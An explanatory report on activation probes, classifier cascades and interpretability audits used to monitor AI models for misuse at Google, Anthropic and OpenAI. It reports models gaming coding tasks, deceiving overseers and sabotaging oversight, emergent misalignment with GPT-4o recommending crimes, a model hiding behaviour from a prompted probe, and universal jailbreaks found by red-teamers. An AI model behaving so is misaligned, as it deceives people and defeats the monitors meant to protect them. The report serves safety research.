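Rolling means don't work well for everything a probe might be trained to detect. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, they did worse than plain averaging on most datasets, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole of it.

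A probe can also read only the last token, since the model has processed the entire text by then and may have gathered the relevant information there. McKenzie and colleagues found that this consistently performed poorly. But *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of probes for rule-breaking content in short texts, reports a mean AUROC of 0.952 for the last token, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean of all tokens.

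Pooling also affects how much typing errors reduce a probe's performance. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that when a probe reads many tokens, errors confined to one part of the text lower performance by at most half a percentage point. Errors spread throughout the text still lower it by about 3.8 points, even with attention or maximum pooling.

### Attention, MultiMax and rolling-mean attention

Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on very long ones. Their designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns x_j into a shorter list y_j. An attention probe then uses two learned lists, a value v and a query q. The value determines a token's score and the query determines how much that score counts:

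f(X) = Σ_j a_j (v · y_j), where a_j = exp(q · y_j) / Σ_k exp(q · y_k)

The weights a_j add up to 1. A probe can have several pairs of v and q, called heads, and add up their results. Different heads can respond to different signs of the same target.

Learned weights help with the malware example, but they help less as the prompt gets longer. Suppose q · y_j is 4 for the ten tokens of the request and 0 for all the others, so each token of the request counts about 55 times as much as an ordinary one. In the 1,000-token prompt, the request gets 36% of the total weight and the score is +1.13, which is enough to raise the alarm. In a 100,000-token prompt, the same request gets only 0.5% of the weight and the score falls to −0.97, because the ordinary tokens have little weight individually but far more than the request in total.

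The MultiMax probe drops the weights and takes the highest score for each head h:

f(X) = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Extra harmless text can't dilute this score. It can raise it, however, because every additional token is another chance for a stray high value.

The rolling-mean attention probe keeps the learned weights but applies them within windows of ten tokens. For a window ending at token t, one head computes

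r_t = Σ_j a_j (v · y_j) / Σ_j a_j, with j running from t − 9 to t

and the probe takes the highest r_t. Tokens outside the window have no effect on r_t, while a stray token inside it has to compete with its neighbours. It can still win if the query gives it a large weight, so this design reduces the problem of the plain maximum without removing it.

### Results on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the sets also contained different kinds of prompts. For example, the harmless training prompts came from one Google product and the harmless test prompts from another.

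The harmless material included security questions that look like attacks, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The researchers made long prompts by surrounding coding questions with whole repositories of open-source code, reaching an average of more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. They removed 1,711 of these attacks, leaving 436, because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data. The training data for the standard probes contained no long prompts.

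The test error is a weighted average of the error rates on all the test sets. A false alarm on ordinary harmless traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, since nearly all real traffic is harmless. A false alarm on a security question that resembles an attack counts less than either.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
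| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe with MultiMax pooling in use | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
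| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The errors follow the same pattern as in the worked example. Averaging almost never caught an attack in a long prompt, and attention did only slightly better. The exponential moving average and MultiMax caught nearly all of these attacks but flagged far more harmless prompts. The exponential moving average also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Only the rolling-mean designs kept both missed attacks and false alarms low without being trained on long prompts, and the researchers selected one of them for further experiments.

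Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations didn't fit in the memory of the specialised chips Google uses for training, so the team had to build a system that kept moving them in and out. The rolling-mean probe's test error was within 0.3 percentage points of the attention probe's, at the ordinary training cost. It therefore looks like the better choice for a company that retrains its probes often.

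Kramár and colleagues write that the rolling-mean probe with MultiMax pooling outperformed all the language models they tested, but their results table shows a lower test error for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error bars are too wide to firmly rank the best probes against the best language models. The results do support the claim that the new probe designs outperform the averaged linear probe, since the selected probe beat it in every statistical resample.

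On a set of public classification tasks, the team's baseline linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while a standard logistic regression from earlier research reached about 0.95. The team attributes the gap to training settings it had tuned for larger probes. Those settings may also explain some of the linear probe's overall error on Gemini. They probably don't explain its failure on long prompts, because dilution would be expected to cause that failure and Anthropic's researchers independently found the same weakness.

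The best probe design depends on the data. On the public tasks, where the training and test texts came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the rolling-mean versions.

The team also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs using a language model and keeps those that score well. It tried about 2,500 programs and arrived at a version of MultiMax without having been given one. Its final design had a test error of 2.53%, about the same as the best human designs.

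None of the probes came close to solving the whole problem. The selected probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Passing the probe's uncertain cases to a language model lowered the overall error further.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The Gemini probes classify what a user sends. Monitoring the model's answer is harder because the monitor should interrupt a harmful answer partway through, but each training label covers an entire exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about chemistry, and only one goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent. Ordinary training would treat the shared paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing the probe towards giving it a 50% probability of being harmful.

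Cunningham, Wei and colleagues dealt with this by changing the loss. They first replace each token's score with the average of the latest 16 scores, z̄_t, so that one odd token can't condemn a text. They then calculate the logistic loss at every token and weight it by how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is:

loss = Σ_t w_t × loss_t, where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k / τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1. Tokens with low scores receive almost no weight, so the probe can rate the shared paragraph as harmless with little penalty. A confident alarm on a harmless answer is weighted heavily, which makes sense in live use because one alarm is enough to cut off everything that follows.

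The researchers compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which human testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Averaging the scores and weighting the loss each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. This probe almost matched a classifier made by retraining Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. In live use, the team replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, so the software has to store only one number between tokens.

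Attention probes can also run token by token, although their formula seems to require going back over the whole text each time. Kramár and colleagues keep a running score A and a running total of the weights, Z. When a new token arrives with value u and query score s, the software updates them:

Z ← Z + exp(s)

A ← A + (exp(s) / Z) × (u − A)

The result is identical to recalculating the full formula, and the software can discard each activation once it has used it.

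### Prompted probes and sparse autoencoders

All the probes described so far use activations that the model produces anyway. Tillman and Mossing tested whether extra computation would make a probe more accurate. They compared a baseline, logistic regression on the last token's activation, with two methods that use more computation. The comparison covered four tasks: detecting harassment and detecting violence in passages labelled by experts, spotting GPT-4o's wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

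The first method, prompted probing, runs the text through the model again with a question at the end, such as "Does the passage contain violence?" The probe reads the model's activations at the last token, where the model has gathered the information needed to answer. Putting the question only at the end worked almost as well as putting it at both ends, and it takes much less computation when a company monitors for several categories. To check a 1,000-token passage for ten categories with 40-token questions, the model processes the passage once and each question once, or 1,400 tokens in total. If a question also came before the passage, the model would have to process the passage ten times, or more than 10,000 tokens.

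The second method uses a sparse autoencoder to translate activations into features. Tillman and Mossing trained an autoencoder with about 512,000 features, roughly 64 of them active on any token, on about 144 billion tokens. For each text, they recorded each feature's highest value. They then kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples and fitted a logistic regression to those. For harassment, ten features were nearly enough when there was plenty of training data.

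Both methods generally beat the baseline, except on film reviews, where the autoencoder probe did worse when it had little data. In those reviews, the useful information seems to be in the last token, so taking maximums over the whole text mostly added noise. Prompted probing had its largest advantage when there were few labelled examples, and the autoencoder probe caught up as the amount of data grew. Combining the two methods did not improve results substantially.

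They also trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. When matched for accuracy on familiar text, prompted probes did at least as well as the baseline on unfamiliar text in all four comparisons, while the autoencoder probes did worse in two.

| Method | Extra cost | When Tillman and Mossing recommend it |
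|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | A second run over the text | There are no labelled examples |
| Plain probe | Almost none | Computing is tight both in training and in use |
| Prompted probe | A second run over the text | There are labelled examples, even only a few, and the second run is affordable |
| Autoencoder probe | Training and running the autoencoder | Labelled examples are plentiful but a second run is too expensive |

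Later work weakens the case for the autoencoder. Tillman and Mossing compared it with a probe that read only one token, while the autoencoder drew on the whole text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes an earlier comparison in which the autoencoder's apparent advantage shrank once the researchers included attention probes on ordinary activations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), classifiers built on autoencoder features never beat probes on the activations themselves. A company that wants only an accurate alarm would do better to try an attention or rolling-mean probe before paying to train an autoencoder.

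Prompted probing has stronger support, but it isn't always worth a second run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried a similar probe for biological-weapons requests, and it performed about as well as their exponential-moving-average probe. They gave illustrative estimates that the prompted probe added 3% to the model's computing, compared with 0.1% for the moving-average probe. The similar performance fits Tillman and Mossing's finding that a prompt helps most when training examples are few, since Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had 70,000.

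Tillman and Mossing didn't compare their probes with a language model retrained for moderation, but they mention that a much smaller model of that kind, trained on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best results on harassment and violence. They also point out a risk in using a monitoring question to detect the model's own misbehaviour. The question reveals that someone is checking, and a model that had learned to deceive its overseers could respond by concealing what the probe is meant to detect. A plain probe avoids this risk because it adds nothing to the text.

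## Setting the alarm threshold and adding a second reviewer

A trained probe gives every request a score, and the company running it has to set the threshold above which a score raises the alarm. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so any threshold will flag some harmless requests, miss some harmful ones, or both. Suppose a security engineer's question about a software flaw scores 2.1 and a criminal's question about the same flaw scores 1.8. A threshold of 1.5 flags both questions, 2.5 flags neither, and 2.0 flags only the engineer's.

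One way to choose a threshold is to set how often the monitor may disturb ordinary users. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of their main classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. If a classifier only passed cases on to another classifier, they set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. At Google, Kramár and colleagues weighted each kind of error and looked for the threshold with the lowest total weighted error.

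### Why most alarms are false

Choosing a threshold is much harder because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a probe has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The probe flags 90 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so under 1% of its alarms are correct (90 of 10,089). A company that blocked every flagged request would block about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one.

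Raising recall would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the probe caught all 100 harmful requests, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

A probe's own probabilities can mislead for the same reason. Builders often train probes on data that is half harmful, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did for their biological-weapons probe. If such a probe is well calibrated on that data and gives a request a 99% probability of being harmful, similar texts are 99 times as common among the harmful training examples as among the harmless ones. But this traffic contains 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so the odds that the request is harmful are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%.

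### What a second reviewer adds

Companies deal with this by building a cascade, in which the probe flags requests for a slower, more accurate reviewer, usually a language model. The reviewer reads only the 10,089 flagged requests, about 1% of the traffic. Even if it is no better than the probe, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it confirms 81 of the 90 harmful requests and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 0.9% to 45%, but the system misses nine more harmful requests.

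This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent errors, so the reviewer is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless request that the probe has flagged than any other harmless request. In practice, their errors tend to overlap. Both monitors may flag a history student's question about a nerve-gas attack because it resembles a dangerous question. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 harmless requests remain flagged instead of about 100.

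| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Reviewer with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Reviewer that confirms 20% of the probe's false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Reviewer that always agrees with the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Lower probe threshold, reviewer with independent errors | 89 | 500 | 15% |

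Overlap is less of a problem among harmful requests. The probe probably catches the more obvious ones, which the reviewer is likely to catch too. But the reviewer never sees the ten that the probe missed. To catch those, the company has to lower the probe's threshold and pay for more reviewing. In the last row of the table, the probe has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the reviewer reads 5% of the traffic.

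### Google's error weights and two thresholds

The weighted error that Kramár and colleagues used to compare their probes has this formula, where e_i is the error rate on one dataset:

error = Σ_i w_i e_i / Σ_i w_i

The weight w_i is 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. To choose the threshold, they used only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the quantity they minimised was

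(50 × false positive rate + 5 × false negative rate) / 55

Under these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if each 0.1-percentage-point rise in the false alarm rate reduces the share of missed attacks by more than 1 point. In the example of a million requests, 0.1 points is about 1,000 harmless requests and 1 point is one harmful request, so stopping one more attack justifies up to about 1,000 false alarms. If harmful requests were ten times as common, it would justify only about 100. A company that uses these weights therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common attacks are in its own traffic.

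The weight of 2 reflects the researchers' view that occasional false alarms on security questions are acceptable. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless short questions about security and 11.5% of harmless security conversations with several turns. It would therefore falsely flag people who work in security far more often than other users.

For the cascade, they replace the single threshold with two. If s is the probe's score for a request, the rule is:

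- if s ≤ τ₁, let the request through
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask the language model and follow its verdict
- if s ≥ τ₂, raise the alarm

With τ₁ = −1 and τ₂ = 3, a request scoring −4 goes through, one scoring 1.2 goes to the language model, and one scoring 5 raises the alarm directly. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which costs more. The researchers also tried a band extending equally far on either side of a single threshold. Two separate thresholds are more flexible because a company can send more cases to the language model on the side where mistakes matter more.

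When the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. Deferring 8% of cases would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything if every prompt cost the same, so the lower figure may describe a cheaper setting, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average.

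Deferring still more cases to Flash raised the error again, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash when the probe's score was extreme. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second reviewer than Flash at every level of cost, even though the estimates left out the cost of Pro's written reasoning. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the evidence is much stronger for a large saving than for higher accuracy.

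### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic reached a similar design after starting with language models alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what to allow and block. The system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

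The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it. It judges the answer in the context of the prompt because a sentence that is harmless in reply to one question can be dangerous in reply to another. The first version used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried to reduce this with a cascade of two language models, and finally with a cascade that starts with a probe.

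| System | Computing cost, last generation = 100 | Refusals on real traffic | Attack attempts by testers | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (last generation) | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and language model together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

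Most of the final saving comes from replacing the first-stage language model with a probe. If the second-stage language model costs 1 unit per exchange, the first stage in the cascade of two language models cost about 0.33 units. It read every exchange and passed on about 10%, which added 0.10 units, for a total of 0.43. The first stage therefore accounted for more than three quarters of the cost. A probe costs almost nothing to run, and Anthropic's passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of the previous cost, which matches the published figure.

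The paper reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with the exchange classifier. The probe accounts for only part of this, because an updated second-stage classifier had already cut compute threefold by itself.

Anthropic's probe keeps a vote after it has passed a case on. The final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where each z is a raw score, before any conversion to a probability. Suppose the system blocks an exchange when z is above 0 and the probe's score is +2. If the language model's score is −4, z is −0.7 and the answer continues. If the language model is less sure and scores −1, z is +0.65 and the system blocks the answer, although the language model alone would have let it through.

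The probe's vote helps because its errors differ from the language model's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked the same attack attempts. The rankings of two language models were more alike than those of the probe and the second-stage language model, even though all of them had learned from similar data. Averaging the probe with the language model also let through fewer attacks than averaging the two language models. The researchers tuned the weights on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well. These findings directly support using a probe as one of the two monitors.

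The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a company runs a system on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. This one covered traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The researchers compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the researchers' own version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073%. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Most refusals can be wrong even when the refusal rate is low. In the example of a million requests, 0.05% is 500 refusals, and at most 100 of them could be correct.

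The attack figures come from red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard so that its developers can fix it. Testers had to find one method that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one such attack on the final system, after 30 hours. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

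The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but there were too few such attacks to establish that it is the strongest. At the last-generation system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 high-risk attacks. If the attempts were independent, a system with that same rate would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The rates for the three newer systems are too close to rank. The guarded model and some of the questions and rewards also changed from test to test. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal methods of attack against the cascade of two language models, though only with substantial effort. The best-supported conclusion is that Anthropic greatly reduced the computation its safeguard needs without visibly weakening it.

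Google's single-layer probe reads only the user's input, so it can act before the model has written anything but can't detect whether the model then refuses. Anthropic's all-layer probe also monitors the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop a dangerous reply partway through. The two systems' error rates aren't comparable because Google tested requests about cyberattacks and Anthropic tested requests about weapons.

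### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes them as a way to detect cyber abuse, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes their use for biological and chemical risks. They run on Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model.

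In higher-risk uses, the classifiers monitor the activations while the model writes. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or resumes it. If the check corrects a false alarm, the user has only a short wait.

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers in a two-stage system that scans all conversations. In the first stage, these classifiers and an updated set of the company's older topic classifiers check only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to match responses against a list of threats and block high-risk responses. A biology student's harmless homework question could therefore reach the second stage, whereas Anthropic's first stage tries to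 pass on only exchanges that look harmful.

| Company | What the probe covers | When the second reviewer steps in | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (research design) | The user's input | The probe is uncertain | The language model, or the probe alone at extreme scores |
| Anthropic | The input and the answer | The probe's score is above a threshold | A weighted average of the two scores |
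| OpenAI | The conversation and the answer in progress | A classifier detects a sensitive topic or possible harm | The second check |

OpenAI's two-stage system had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult set of cases. OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures, so readers can't tell from them how many legitimate users the system would interrupt.

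The results offer rare evidence of how far errors overlap in practice. For cybersecurity, the system caught 74.9% of cases from the prompt and 79.8% from the model's output. If the misses were independent, about 5.1% of cases (25.1% × 20.2%) would escape both checks. Going by the overall figure, 19.4% escaped. For biology, independence would predict about 1.3%, compared with 5.2% in the results. This assumes that the overall figure counts cases caught at either point, which is consistent with it being higher than the other two. If so, checking the prompt as well as the output added almost nothing for cybersecurity, which is understandable because the same kind of system made both checks.

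OpenAI tries to reduce such overlap by training the model's own refusals on biology separately from the classifiers. It also relies on serious cyber operations taking dozens to hundreds of turns. If a monitor had an independent 80% chance of catching each harmful turn, the chance of it missing ten in a row would be about one in ten million. A universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests, removes that protection because it makes the monitor fail on every turn.

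The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers knew much more about the safeguards than an outside attacker would. Before launch, OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The recall figures on a fixed test set are therefore a poor guide to how well the system stops a determined attacker.

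### Probes in current products

OpenAI has kept this system in its later models. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes the same activation classifiers and the same two stages. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each keep the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 versions, and Luna's do not include activation classifiers. OpenAI's "dots", agents that run continuously on a user's behalf, use Astra's misuse monitor. Google's Gemini also runs probes against cyberattacks, but Kramár and colleagues don't say whether it uses their exact cascade.

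It is less clear whether probes guard the newest Claude models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say their probe cascade guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, lists new classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. "Classifier" can mean a probe or a separate language model, so the word alone doesn't establish that Fable 5 uses probes.

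When these classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, Fable 5 doesn't simply refuse. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. What happens after an alarm should affect where a company sets its threshold. Let p be the real probability that a request is harmful, C_alarm the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Acting on the request is worthwhile when

p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

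If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the company should refuse whenever p is above about 0.1%. If a pause or an answer from a weaker model is only a hundredth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold for that step falls to about 0.001%. A company using milder responses can therefore set off many more alarms, but users notice them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent people to Opus 4.8.

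Both companies openly accept some false positives in order to release more capable models. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a deliberately wide safety margin for cybersecurity that still blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

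## Examining a model's internals before release

Before releasing a model, a company also wants to find problems that no probe covers because nobody has thought to label them, such as a strange habit caused by faulty training data or a goal that never appears in the model's output. Auditors look for these with tools that are too slow for live monitoring.

These tools suggest explanations but do not confirm them, so an auditor uses the activations to form a hypothesis and then tests it another way. One common test is steering, in which the auditor adds a pattern to the model's activations, or removes it, and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Rewording the prompt or searching the training data can also support a hypothesis or rule it out.

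At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this order when they investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, written descriptions of the activations referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples.

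### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns, without any labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very long list. If x is the activation, f_i is the strength of feature i and d_i is that feature's direction, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

where b is a fixed list of numbers. A small network computes the strengths from x. Training adjusts this network and the directions together to minimise

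loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features with f_i > 0)

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the constant λ sets how much extra error is worth accepting to use one fewer feature. Some versions penalise the sum of the features' strengths instead of the number of active features.

Suppose x = (3.2, 3.9), b is zero and the list contains three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild x exactly. The third alone, at a strength of 5.04, gives about (3.02, 4.03), with an error of 0.05. If λ is 0.5, the loss is 1.00 with two features and 0.55 with one, so training favours using one. If λ is 0.01, the loss is 0.02 with two features and 0.06 with one, so training favours using two.

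Without the penalty, the autoencoder could activate thousands of features weakly on every token, and few would match anything a person could name. After training, researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and proposing a concept that the texts have in common.

### Persona features in OpenAI's models

Researchers had found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

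To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared it before and after this training:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They gave the original and retrained models 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and measured how much each feature's average strength had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of 1,000 features that had risen most.
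4. They kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
5. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activations suppressed such answers. The average rise in its activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

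Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

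The steering results support this explanation because adding the feature made the models' answers worse and subtracting it improved them. A feature that only accompanied misalignment could distinguish the models just as well, but subtracting it would probably not improve their answers.

The evidence for early warning is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples and found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But they had chosen the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. The models with 5% bad data also passed the misalignment test, so a company that acted on the signal might stop a model that would never have caused trouble.

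A model trained to cheat on coding problems provides better evidence. It scored 0% on the misalignment questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before training. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so the feature's increased activity was a sign of a problem that the misalignment questions had not detected.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the search without the 44 questions, using only the texts they had retrained the model on. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, few enough for an auditor to read through. But the auditor would still need to know what misbehaviour to look for when steering. The researchers describe their case as fairly easy, because the misbehaviour was obvious and the retraining short. After longer training, a model's activations may change so much that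 an autoencoder trained beforehand no longer describes them well.

A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), extracts persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of random directions. Extracting the directions first addresses one weakness of the OpenAI study, because they can't be a by-product of the training that made the model misaligned.

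Finding this kind of misalignment early could be useful because it was easy to reverse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, further training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers. They don't expect every kind of misalignment to be this easy to reverse.

### Anthropic's persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors start from a character trait that someone has already named. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated process needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It produces one group of examples that show the trait and another group that don't, and subtracts their average activations:

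v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

To steer the model, researchers replace an activation x with x + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. For monitoring, they measure how far new activations lie along v, much as a linear probe would. They could, for example, check whether retraining had made a model more inclined to flatter its users, and then subtract v to counteract the change.

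A persona vector takes much less computation than a sparse autoencoder with millions of features, and its meaning is clearer from the start. But it can reveal only traits that someone thought to describe. OpenAI's search found sarcasm, which few auditors would have listed as a dangerous trait. Auditors could use an autoencoder to find new traits, then track them with persona vectors, which would take less computation.

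### Google's negative result

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they helped with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether they helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that used kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. They expected probes built on a few of the autoencoders' features to work better on new jailbreaks, because these probes would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

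On Google's Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary linear probe did better on unfamiliar data than probes built on autoencoder features, scoring an AUROC of 0.999. The best single feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

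The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the original activations. On the unfamiliar data, this lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05, which suggests the autoencoders had discarded some information about harmful intent.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because the harmless set included questions while every harmful prompt was an instruction. The researchers fixed this before the main tests, and the fix probably improved the ordinary probes too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods can find such flaws about as well as autoencoders can.

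Because of these results and similar failures elsewhere, the team gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. It planned instead to compare models before and after training, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that write out their reasoning.

Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the hidden-objective audit described below, disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that even with a perfect autoencoder, probes built on a few features might not perform much better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers do better on such data when they rely on only a few concepts, rather than testing autoencoders in particular. A member of Google's team replied that harmful intent is a concept worth finding, so a large gap still counts against autoencoders. The team member added that the change of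 priorities was based on many results, and that autoencoders were most promising for discovery and for suggesting hypotheses.

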